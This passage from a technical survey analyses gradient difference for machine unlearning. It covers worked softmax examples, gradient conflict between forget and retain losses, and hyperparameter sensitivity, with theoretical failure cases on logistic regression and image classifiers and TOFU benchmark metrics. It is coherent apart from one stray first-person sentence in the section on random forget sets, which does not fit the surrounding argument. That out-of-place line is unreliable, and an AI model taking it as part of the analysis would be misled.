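Take a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, where the first is the one to forget, and let the step size be 1. The target's logit falls by 0.30. The others rise by 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. Further steps under the same rule give:

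| Steps taken | Target | Second token | Third token | Fourth token | Next fall in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.409 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.154 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.778 | 0.131 | 0.009 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.899 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

Ascent raises the scores of all the other tokens, which Cha and colleagues criticize as indiscriminate, but the increases are very unequal. In this example, nearly all the lost probability goes to the token that was already second most likely, and the third and fourth tokens become less likely than they were at the start. Whether the result is sensible depends on whether the second token fits the sentence, which the rule does not take into account.

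The calculation also treats the logits as independently adjustable, but training a real model changes weights that every context shares. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that, under its own loss, even a logit with a zero derivative can move because the weights that produce it have changed. A step that makes one answer less likely can therefore alter predictions in unrelated text.

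### The forget term strengthens while the retain term fades

In the last column of the table, the fall in the target logit grows from 0.30 to 0.98 as the token becomes less likely. *CE-U* (2025) describes this as the opposite of what unlearning needs. When the model is confident of a token it should forget, $1 - p$ is close to zero and ascent barely lowers the token's logit, but ascent pushes at nearly full strength once the token is improbable.

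Descent on the retain data follows the same rule with the signs reversed. A retain token with probability 0.99 gets an upward push of 0.01, and at 0.999 the push is 0.001. This is harmless in ordinary training, where a model that already predicts a text well needs little correction, but in gradient difference it creates a growing imbalance. If a forget token and a retain token both start at 0.99, the two pushes are equal. Once the forget token has fallen to 0.02, its push is 0.98, which is 98 times the push on a retain token still at 0.99.

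Wang and colleagues explain the imbalance by writing the gradient of $\log p$ as $\tfrac{1}{p}\nabla p$ and noting that the factor $1/p$ gives more and more weight to tokens the model has largely forgotten. The factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, but $\nabla p$ shrinks at the same time. With respect to the target logit, $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$, so the product is again $1-p$, which cannot exceed 1. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, accordingly describe the forget gradient of gradient difference as bounded but non-vanishing.

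That limit applies only to the logits. The gradient for the weights also depends on how sensitive the logits are to each weight, and this sensitivity has no fixed limit. It seems to have grown a great deal in Wang and colleagues' experiment with pure ascent. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, then trained it to forget 5% of the data over about 60 steps. They tracked the dot product between the gradient of the ascent objective and the gradient of the loss on the forget data, which fell from about zero to −350,000. Since the two gradients are opposites here, the product is minus the squared length of the gradient, so that length must have reached several hundred. The product fell fastest between steps 20 and 40.

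### When the retain loss rises anyway

A retain term in the loss does not guarantee that the retain loss falls. One step moves the weights by $\eta(f - r)$. For a small step, each loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\,(r \cdot f - |r|^2)$$

$$\Delta L_f \approx \eta\,(|f|^2 - r \cdot f)$$

The squared terms give the direct effects, with descent lowering the retain loss by $\eta|r|^2$ and ascent raising the forget loss by $\eta|f|^2$. The dot product $r \cdot f$ gives the side effect of each part on the other's loss. It equals $|r|\,|f|$ times the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and it is positive when the same change of weights would raise both losses. This is called gradient conflict, because the developer wants the forget loss to rise and the retain loss to fall.

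Suppose the model already predicts the retain data well, so that $|r| = 0.2$, while $|f| = 2$ and the cosine is 0.3. Then $r \cdot f = 0.12$, $|r|^2 = 0.04$ and $|f|^2 = 4$. The retain loss changes by $\eta(0.12 - 0.04) = +0.08\,\eta$ and the forget loss by $\eta(4 - 0.12) = +3.88\,\eta$. The forget loss rises as intended, but the retain loss rises too, because ascent on the forget data raises it three times as much as descent on the retain data lowers it.

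In general, the retain loss rises whenever the cosine is larger than $|r|/|f|$, which is only 0.1 in the example. This threshold drops further as the retain gradient shrinks and the forget gradient grows, so even a slight alignment between the two gradients is enough to raise the retain loss.

The rise in loss on the retain sample eventually limits itself. As the model gets worse on the retain data, $|r|$ increases, and $|r|^2$ increases faster than $r \cdot f$. If $|f|$ and the cosine stay the same, the retain loss stops rising when $|r|$ reaches 0.6, three times its starting value. The forget loss is still rising at that point, by $3.64\,\eta$ per step, and if this increases $|f|$, the balance point moves. This may be what happened in TOFU, where gradient difference followed a zig-zag path: the model's general usefulness dropped sharply and then partly recovered, while the quality of the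 forgetting improved and then declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balancing of the two losses.

Continual learning used the same comparison of gradients before unlearning did. *GRU* (2025) traces it to Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato that adjusts each update so that it does not increase the loss on past tasks. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use $r \cdot f$ to measure how hard an unlearning request is. They prove that, if the gradients' lengths are fixed, the smallest possible harm to the retain data never decreases as $r \cdot f$ increases.

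They also work out when harm is unavoidable. Suppose a step of fixed length must raise the forget loss by at least a fraction $s$ of the most that any step of that length could. To first order, this is possible without raising the retain loss exactly when the cosine between the gradients is at most $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. With the worked example's cosine of 0.3, a harmless step exists for any $s$ up to about 0.95, so the damage there was avoidable. A step at right angles to $r$ would have achieved 95% of the fastest forgetting with no first-order change in the retain loss, but subtracting the two gradients does not find that step. Some later methods change the direction of the update for this reason.

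As the cosine between the forget and retain gradients rises, fewer steps can improve both objectives. If the forget and retain sets are identical, no step can help one objective without hurting the other. The severity of the conflict can also vary by direction. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) breaks the update to a weight matrix into directions and shows that, where the two gradients strongly conflict, a step along that direction can improve one objective only by worsening the other.

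### What each setting controls

The weight $\beta$ sets the ratio of descent on the retain loss to ascent on the forget loss. The retain loss falls only if $\beta/(1-\beta)$ exceeds $r \cdot f / |r|^2$, which is 3 in the worked example, so $\beta$ has to exceed 0.75. With $\beta = 0.9$, the retain loss falls by $0.024\,\eta$ and the forget loss rises by $0.292\,\eta$. But a weight that works at the start may fail later. If $|r|$ shrinks to 0.05 and nothing else changes, $\beta$ has to exceed about 0.92, so 0.9 is too small.

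In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested three weights on five models, unlearning 10% of TOFU from each. The first number in each cell measures how much of the forgotten text the model could still reproduce, and the second measures how well it answered questions about the retained authors. Before unlearning, both numbers were 1.000 or just below.

| Model | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
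|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.805 / 0.992 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.041 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.305 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.029 / 0.381 | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.810 / 0.851 | 0.011 / 0.324 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.410 / 0.517 |

Increasing the weight on the retain loss helped every model keep more of what it was meant to retain, but also more of the text it was meant to forget. The best weight for one model did not predict the best weight for another. At a weight of 0.9, Phi-1.5 forgot almost nothing, while Falcon-1B, a model of similar size, lost nearly all the text it was meant to forget and more than half of its score on the retained authors. No weight in the table gave both good forgetting and good retention.

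*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* gets the same effect with two step sizes, one for the forget loss and one for the retain loss. In a plain gradient update, making the forget step size a tenth of the retain step size is the same as giving the forget loss a tenth of the retain loss's weight.

The learning rate $\eta$ scales both changes equally in the first-order formulas, so it seems to affect only the speed. It matters more than that because the formulas hold only for small steps. Writing $g = \beta r - (1-\beta) f$ for the combined gradient and $H$, as before, for the second derivatives of the retain loss, Bu and colleagues use the more accurate expansion

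$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\, r \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

They found that the last term was positive in most steps of their experiments. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term and quadruples the last, so a step that would lower the retain loss at a small rate can raise it at a larger one. If $r \cdot g$ is already negative, as in the worked example with equal weights, a smaller rate only makes the retain loss rise more slowly.

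The usable range of learning rates can be narrow. Using a variant of gradient difference that rescales the two gradients to equal length, Bu and colleagues found that Phi-1.5 failed to forget at a learning rate of 0.00001. At 0.0001, its score on retained questions fell from 100% to about 50%. They also tried a scheduler that re-estimates a suitable rate every ten steps. With ordinary gradient difference and $\beta = 0.9$, the scheduler reduced Phi-1.5's recall of the forgotten text from 0.81 to 0.20, but the model's score on retained data also fell, from 0.99 to 0.42.

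The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the learning rate. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, compared gradient difference under an ordinary optimiser and a second-order one, which adjusts each weight's step according to how sharply the loss curves. On TOFU, Llama2-7B originally answered 85% of the forget questions correctly. After unlearning, it still answered 73% correctly with the ordinary optimiser, but only 10% with the second-order one. Accuracy on retained questions was similar, at 77% and 72% respectively. For OLMo-1B, forgetting was similar under both optimisers, but accuracy on general facts fell from 49% to under 1% with the ordinary optimiser and to 38% with the second-order one. Results reported for gradient difference therefore depend on the optimiser and its settings as well as the loss.

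More training steps make the model forget more, but they also give the forget gradient more time to grow and small rises in the retain loss more time to accumulate. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) says that researchers typically limit pure ascent to a few passes through the data because the model collapses if it goes on longer. Cha and colleagues still had problems after adding a retain term. They used gradient difference with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, to remove 32 passages from a model with 125 million weights. After 20 passes through the data, the model had not forgotten enough. When they trained it for longer or raised the learning rate until it had forgotten enough, it lost much of its ability to reason and hold a dialogue.

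The retain data determine what the descent protects. Consider some other knowledge that appears in neither set, and let $g_o$ be the gradient of the model's loss on it. One step of plain gradient difference changes this loss by

$$\eta\,(g_o \cdot f - g_o \cdot r)$$

The retain term helps only as far as $g_o$ overlaps with $r$. If the retain data share nothing with this knowledge, the second product is close to zero, and the retain term does little to counteract any damage from the ascent. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* explains that a retain loss cannot fully prevent catastrophic forgetting because no retain set covers everything the model knows.

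Developers therefore have to guess where damage is likely. Maini and colleagues suggest using retain data close in meaning to the forget set. *Opt-Out* (2024) argues that general text is probably not enough to separate what a model knows about one person from related knowledge. To forget 20 subjects, it built a retain set of 144 neighbouring subjects from Wikipedia pages linked to theirs. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes subjects directly connected to the target from those that only share its context, as Petrarch does with Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Italian humanist. The paper also cites earlier evidence that performance drops most on questions worded like the forget questions, whatever their subject.

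Close neighbours of the forget set most need protection, but their gradients are also likely to be similar to the forget set's. This makes $r \cdot f$ larger, so protecting them creates more conflict. The kind of retain data may matter more than the amount. *RA$^2$* (2026), which tested a different unlearning method, reduced its retain set from 500 passages to 25 while showing the model the same total number of examples. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25, and it did not decline steadily in between. No comparable result shows that gradient difference would work with so small a set.

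### Why the loss supplies no stopping point

The total loss has no lower limit, as Du and colleagues warned. Suppose the retain loss is 0.1 and the forget loss is 2, which makes the total −1.9. If further training raises the retain loss to 3 and the forget loss to 20, the total falls to −17. The second model scores far better on the total loss, although it has lost much of what it was supposed to keep. Its forget loss is also far higher than the loss of about 10.4 per token that a model would have if it knew nothing and gave equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) blames the missing limit for the gibberish that models produced even when training included a retain term.

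With equal weights, the average update is zero only where the two gradients are equal ($r = f$), so that descent on the retain loss cancels ascent on the forget loss. Yin and colleagues' analysis allows for the retain term holding training at such a point. But this condition restricts only the gradients, so the forget loss could still be far from the retrained model's.

Training therefore needs a stopping rule separate from the loss, such as Jang and colleagues' comparison with unseen text. *H2DF* (2026) builds a similar limit into training by setting a target range for the forget loss, based on comparable text the model never trained on. Maini and colleagues instead ran gradient difference for five passes, regardless of the forget loss.

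## What mathematical analysis shows about ascent combined with descent

Stopping gradient difference at the right moment helps only if training passes close to the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that it often doesn't, because the forget set and the retain set usually have a lot in common. Ascent on the forget set then also damages the model's performance on the retain set, even where retraining would have changed performance on neither. The proofs concern very simple models, so their relevance to language models depends on which assumptions still hold there.

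### Forget sets chosen at random

Suppose a developer picks the forget set by drawing examples at random from the training data. The retrained model never saw these examples, so for that model they are no different from test data. Its accuracy on the forget set, $\mathrm{Acc}_F$, should be close to its accuracy on test data, $\mathrm{Acc}_T$. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues put a number on "close". For a forget set of $n$ examples and any gap $\epsilon$,

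$$\Pr\bigl(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 500 examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below one in 10,000. With 10 examples, the right-hand side is larger than 1, so the bound puts no limit on that chance.

The lemma applies to any kind of model and requires only independent random draws from the population that the test data represents. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* shows the effect in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random half of the training images marked for removal. A classifier retrained without them was right on 91.1% of the removed images and 90.7% of the test images. Gradient ascent, at the settings used, left accuracy on the removed images at 99.9%. Correct unlearning would have lowered it by about nine points, and any further errors would have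 moved the model away from the retrained one.

The lemma assumes a random forget set, but people ask developers to remove specific material, such as a biography or a novel. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) also describes the forget sets that arise in practice as non-random. GPT-4 made up the authors in TOFU, so the retrained model has no information about where a forgotten author was born. The lemma still holds there if the experimenters choose the authors at random, but the matching test data would be questions about other invented authors who are absent from the training data. The model would get most of those questions wrong, so the correct target is a high error rate on the forget set, and ascent at least starts in the right direction.

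I would be too generous, though, to let this reply cover the whole text.

An answer that gives a birthplace contains a few tokens that the retrained model could not predict, but it would predict the ordinary grammar and phrasing about as well as the original model does. Ascent on the answer raises the loss on all these tokens. For the ordinary ones, the forget and retain data are nearly as alike as in a random split. This is an inference from the lemma that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues did not test, since all their experiments use image classifiers. They also hold that a good algorithm should do no harm with any forget set, including a random one.

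### A feature that both sets share

Their second result concerns forget sets that are not random. It works out where gradient difference ends up in logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature of a sample by a weight, adds up the results and classifies by the sign of the total. Write $x$ for a sample's features, $w$ for the weights and $y$ for its label, which is 1 or −1. In place of the usual logistic loss they use $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which is easier to solve. They also add a ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$, which keeps the weights small. Gradient difference then minimises

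$$\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{\text{retain}} e^{-y\,w\cdot x} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{\text{forget}} e^{-y\,w\cdot x} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$$

where $n_r$ and $n_f$ are the sizes of the two sets.

Two assumptions make this solvable. Samples that have one feature share no other feature with the rest of the data, so each weight is a separate problem. And the feature always points to the correct label, with $y$ times its value equal to 1. Let $m_r$ retained samples and $m_f$ forget samples have the feature. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\,e^{w} = k$, and the solution of this equation is by definition the Lambert function, $w = W(k)$. Only $k$ differs between the three models:

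$$k_{\text{original}} = \frac{m_r + m_f}{\lambda\,(n_r+n_f)}, \qquad k_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{m_r}{\lambda\, n_r}, \qquad k_{\text{difference}} = \frac{m_r}{\lambda\, n_r} - \frac{m_f}{\lambda\, n_f}$$

In an example with a ridge of 0.1, 100 of the 900 retained samples and 10 of the 100 forget samples have the feature. Then $k$ is 1.1 for the original model, 1.111 for the retrained model and 0.111 for the gradient-difference model, which gives weights of about 0.602, 0.606 and 0.100, respectively.

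Retraining raises the weight slightly because the feature is slightly more common in the retain set (11.1%) than in the full data (11.0%), but gradient difference lowers it by about 0.5. The objective subtracts the forget set's average loss from the retain set's, and the forget set is one-ninth the size, so each forget sample counts as much as nine retained ones. The 10 forget samples with the feature therefore cancel 90 of the 100 retained samples with it. Stopping early doesn't help, because every step moves the weight down, away from its retrained value.

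The outcome depends on how common the feature is in the forget set. With the other numbers unchanged, the formulas give:

| Forget samples with the feature | Original weight | Retrained weight | Gradient-difference weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.100 |
| 12 | 0.609 | 0.606 | −0.098 |
| 15 | 0.619 | 0.606 | no finite solution |

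With 2 to 11 samples, gradient difference moves the weight in the wrong direction. With 12 or more, the feature is more common in the forget set, so retraining also lowers the weight, but gradient difference lowers it far too much. With 15 or more, gradient difference keeps lowering the weight indefinitely.

That runaway comes from the substitute loss, which grows exponentially on misclassified samples. The ordinary logistic loss grows only in proportion to the weight, so the ridge penalty would eventually stop the fall. Gradient difference still moves the weight in the wrong direction under the logistic loss. In the case of 10 samples, the original weight is 0.433 and retraining gives 0.436, but gradient difference gives 0.054. Reducing the forget term's coefficient reduces the error, but in this case it has to drop below about a ninetieth of the retain term's before the weight ends up above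 the original, as it does with retraining, and by then the procedure is almost entirely ordinary training on the retain set.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyze a case where the retain and forget sets overlap only partly, with each sample having a little of the other set's feature. They could not solve this case exactly, but their bounds give a range of overlaps and forget-set sizes for which gradient difference ultimately moves the model in the wrong direction from the original.

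Every weight in a language model affects more than one feature, so these numbers can't be used to predict the size of any effect there, but the cancellation could well occur. If a sentence pattern is equally common in the two sets, retraining would leave the model's use of it unchanged, while an equal-weighted difference of averages would cancel the pattern's contributions and leave no training signal to preserve it.

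It is less clear whether gradient difference converges in a language model. The retain term may hold it at a stationary point, but Yin and colleagues place that point on the edge of collapse, and without the retain term they saw the loss on retained data explode within tens of steps. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that if the logits are already heading to infinity, ascent makes the weights and gradients of the final layer grow without limit, and it extends the argument to gradient difference. The proof does not show that the logits must start to diverge, but the paper does report excessive weight growth in actual training with gradient difference.

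### Damage that further training cannot repair

Developers often follow ascent with more training on the retain set, in the hope of repairing the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example in which this fails. Their classifier has two weights and sees a position $x$ along with its square. There are 14 samples at four positions:

| Position | Label | Samples | Of these, to forget |
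|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

The best boundary for the full data misclassifies the single sample at position 3 and classifies the other 13 correctly. Retraining without the two forget samples produces the same boundary, which correctly classifies 11 of the 12 retained samples.

In gradient difference, the two forget samples at position 4 exactly cancel the two retained samples there, so position 4 no longer affects the loss. Training therefore moves to a different boundary, which classifies the other ten retained samples correctly but misclassifies the two at position 4. This boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further descent on the retain set stays there.

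The researchers chose the data to produce this failure, but they say that changing how the two terms are weighted would not rule it out, because a similar example exists for any ratio. If forget samples count double, for instance, deleting one sample instead of two is enough. The example proves that later training is not guaranteed to repair the model. It doesn't show how often real networks get stuck, and a model with billions of weights has many more directions in which to escape than a model with two. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues saw usefulness partly recover while gradient difference was still running.

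### Tests on image classifiers

To see whether larger networks fail in the same way, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They scored the results with KLoM (KL divergence of margins), a measure that Georgiev and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 models on the full data and apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train 100 models without the forget set.
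3. For a given image, compute every model's margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the correct class to the others.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the margins of the two groups.

A score of zero means the unlearned and retrained models behave the same way on the image. The researchers report the 95th percentile over the images in each set, so a method cannot score well by handling only the easy ones. Georgiev and colleagues point out that KLoM detects a failure that membership inference attacks miss. A classifier that answers at random treats forgotten and unseen images alike, so it passes such an attack, but it gets a poor KLoM score because the retrained models don't answer at random.

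The experiment used nine forget sets. Three were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six had the same sizes but contained images with related effects on the model, which the researchers identified by estimating how much each training image influences the prediction on every other. They tried 35 settings of pure ascent and 48 settings that combined ascent with descent on the retain set, and reported every run.

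Most runs either left the model close to where it started or broke it. Some pure-ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on random forget sets but caused significant damage elsewhere. No run showed any sign of unlearning on images that followed the strongest pattern of influence. Some runs that combined ascent and descent improved on a set drawn from the second-strongest pattern without breaking the model. They used about 25% of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

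Some runs also appeared to succeed on the set of 10 random images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", because finding those runs requires using the KLoM score to choose the learning rate and stopping time, and computing that score requires the retrained models that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. On an easy dataset, a method could also look successful while doing almost nothing. In a test of removing 10% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, models that had unlearned nothing scored 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on validation images.

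The researchers attribute the failures to correlation between the forget and retain sets. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the structured forget sets differ from the random ones both in how influential their images are and in how they relate to the retain set. The paper offers only an intuition for why the strongest pattern is the hardest, and it doesn't determine which correlations do the most harm.

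### Missing targets

Georgiev and colleagues give another reason for these failures, the "missing targets" problem. The retrained model's loss on each forget example is unknown during ascent, and it may be far above the current loss for one example and almost equal to it for another. The retain term can also be wrong. If the forget set contained examples similar to a retained one, retraining would raise the loss on the retained example, but gradient difference trains the model to keep that loss low.

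When SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, unlearned a forget set from CIFAR-10, the model's outputs on different images matched those of the retrained models at different times. Many then overshot, so no single stopping time suits all the images.

The clearest evidence that the targets matter comes from an experiment in which Georgiev and colleagues trained a model to match a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and part of the retain set. The model came close to the retrained model everywhere, using less than 5% of the computation of retraining. It rarely overshot, because each example had a target value at which to stop. In practice the developer doesn't have the retrained model's outputs, so the full method predicts them by estimating how each training example affects each prediction. The most accurate estimates required training thousands of models beforehand. The tests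 covered only image classifiers with few classes, and the researchers say that extending the method to language modelling would take a lot of computation.

Another experiment applied ascent combined with descent to ridge regression, a linear model with squared error and a ridge penalty. The model had to forget five of 100 random data points, each with 400 features. Its weights at first moved rapidly towards the retrained solution, then went past it and diverged. In the logistic-regression result, even the first step goes the wrong way. The two cases differ in how much the forgotten and retained data overlap. With 400 random features, each forgotten point has directions that the other points barely share, and less than 0.01% of the change that retraining would make lay in directions that the retained points cover. In the logistic example, the forgotten samples have no direction of their own.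 A forgotten biography probably contains both kinds of material, since few other texts link that person to those facts but many share its wording.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* describes the harm in the overlapping case.

This 2026 paper considers linear regression with a single deleted point $x_f$. Each ascent step moves the weights along $x_f$, so the prediction for a retained point $x$ changes in proportion to $x \cdot x_f$. The unlearned model therefore differs from the retrained model mainly on the retained points most similar to the deleted one, and an average over the whole retain set can hide this difference.

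*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that a single ascent step can unlearn an example in linear models and small two-layer networks while the model keeps its ability to generalise. The proof requires that training has nearly converged and that the examples are almost at right angles to one another. It also requires a particular step size, calculated from how much the trained solution depends on the example. If the solution doesn't depend on it, the step size is zero. The step size supplies the target that ascent otherwise lacks, but the theory gives no way to calculate it for a language model.

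Even a known target may not be enough, because the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the original model saw its data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares two linear models that trained on the same data in different orders and then unlearn the same forget set by ascent. With squared error, each step multiplies the part of their difference that affects the forget set by a factor greater than 1. At a factor of 1.1, that part is 117 times larger after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up near one retrained model. The theorem covers pure ascent, and a retain term might slow the divergence. However, language models typically train in stages, so the order of the data does make them differ in practice.

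### Where the lost probability goes

Gradient ascent on one token shifts probability from that token to others, and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that the other tokens gain in proportion to the probability they already had. If the forgotten word had probability 0.70 and a synonym had 0.20, reducing the word's probability to zero would raise the synonym's to about 0.67, and the model would express the same idea in different words.

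This derivation assumes that ascent leaves the gaps between the other tokens' logits unchanged. But in the previous section's four-token example, ascent widened these gaps and moved nearly all the lost probability to the most likely alternative. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that, for a model whose logits can move freely, an ascent step always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. The effect gets stronger as the target becomes less likely, so continuing ascent on an already improbable answer concentrates the remaining probability even more.

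*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* looked for this in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, while it unlearned 10% of TOFU. The researchers generated a range of answers to the forget questions with the original model and sorted them by probability. Another language model judged the most likely answers to be the closest in meaning to the original answers. During gradient ascent, the most likely answers at first became more probable, then fell sharply in probability as the whole model degraded. The model may therefore still paraphrase the forgotten fact if training stops early, or break if training continues.

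The mathematics behind this account describes one small training step and assumes that the influence of one example on another stays roughly constant during training, so it is better suited to explaining the early shift towards paraphrases than the later collapse. The experiment also used ascent without a retain term. Adding one does not directly train the model on the forget questions, which are not in the retain set, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the early shift.

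### Learned features and correlated gradients

A retrained model can also rely on different features from the original. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that deleting a very small share of the data can have this effect. In their example, every input contains a shortcut that reveals the label, along with two numbers whose product points to the right label in the retained data and the wrong one in the forget set. These two patterns cancel out across the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. After deletion, the product becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it almost entirely. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method must therefore make the original model learn to use the product.

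The deleted share can be tiny only because its signal grows as the share shrinks. When the deleted share is 1% of the data, the product is 99 times larger in the forget set than in the retain set. Dolgova and colleagues show that pure ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the features but can take nearly as long as retraining. They did not analyse gradient difference in this setting.

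Dolgova and colleagues tested NegGrad+, the weighted form of gradient difference, on image classifiers that had to forget 20% of CIFAR-100. They then froze each network except for its final layer and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. On their measure of missing features, where the retrained model scores zero, the original model scored 0.049 and the NegGrad+ model scored 0.144. By this measure, unlearning left the model further from the retrained model than it had been at the start. Seven other methods also scored worse than the original, though one only barely. Accuracy on the flowers was 90.3% for the retrained model, 89.7% for the original and 84.4% after NegGrad+. Dolgova and colleagues also prove that two models with identical outputs but different features can start to disagree after a single further training step, so a test run immediately after unlearning can miss the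 difference.

The overlap between the sets also appears in their gradients. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* proves that if the combined update is small in some direction although its ascent and descent parts are not, those parts must oppose each other. When the combined update is at most half as long as the sum of the two parts' lengths, the cosine between them is −0.5 or lower. The conflict described in the previous section therefore tends to lie in directions where the combined update is weak.

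How closely the forget and retain gradients align depends partly on the original training. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises well only after much more training. They applied the same unlearning methods to networks from before and after this change. The forget and retain gradients were less aligned in the later networks, which also lost less accuracy on retained data. The tests covered image classifiers and a language model on a task like TOFU. The later networks had trained five to six times longer and already generalised better before unlearning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient alignment. Liang and Li do not recommend training this long in practice.

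They also count lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but the lemma on random sets gives reason to doubt this. In one test on a small image classifier, the forget set was 15% of the images in two classes. After SCRUB, accuracy on those images was 25.1% for the earlier network and 3.7% for the later one. A retrained model would still learn from the other 85% of the images in those classes and would probably recognise many of the forgotten ones, so 3.7% may well be the worse result.

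## How the method scores as a baseline in benchmark experiments

Researchers have tested most of that theory on linear models and image classifiers. For language models, much of the evidence on gradient difference comes from papers that use it as a baseline, a simple existing method that a new one should beat. The comparison is informative only if researchers run the baseline well, but in some of the best-known benchmarks they tested gradient difference at a single fixed setting.

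Gradient difference is a convenient baseline because it needs only the data to forget, the data to keep and the ordinary training loss. Many other methods also need a second model, such as a frozen copy of the original or a classifier trained for the purpose. Gradient difference is also fast. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) timed several methods for removing 10% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B. Gradient difference took 55 seconds. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which pushes less strongly against a text as the text becomes less likely, took 137 seconds, partly because it made three passes through the data while gradient difference made one. The paper's own method took 471 seconds, and retraining on the remaining data took 1,224. Gradient difference used more memory than NPO, however, with a peak of about 96 gigabytes compared with 70.

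### How TOFU measures forgetting and usefulness

In a trial run for TOFU, GPT-4 generated 50 fictional authors who were too alike. Most were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" kept appearing in their book titles. A model could guess such facts without having trained on them. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the titles with words from a list of real books.

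One of the metrics is ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on the fictitious authors and 0.98 afterwards. The first score is well above zero because a wrong answer can share a lot of phrasing with the right one.

The benchmark reports two numbers, model utility and forget quality. Model utility covers three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: the retained invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score, and a "truth ratio". They combine the nine resulting scores with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

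The truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one. For the question of what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer in the same form of words says romance. Write $q$ for the question, $\tilde a$ for a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\hat a$ for a wrong answer and $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer. Then

$$R = \frac{\text{average over five wrong answers of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

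The exponents remove the advantage of short answers. The ratio uses the paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact original wording. A ratio far below 1 means the model still gives the true answer a much higher probability than false ones. The benchmark's utility score uses $\max(0, 1-R)$ so that higher is better.

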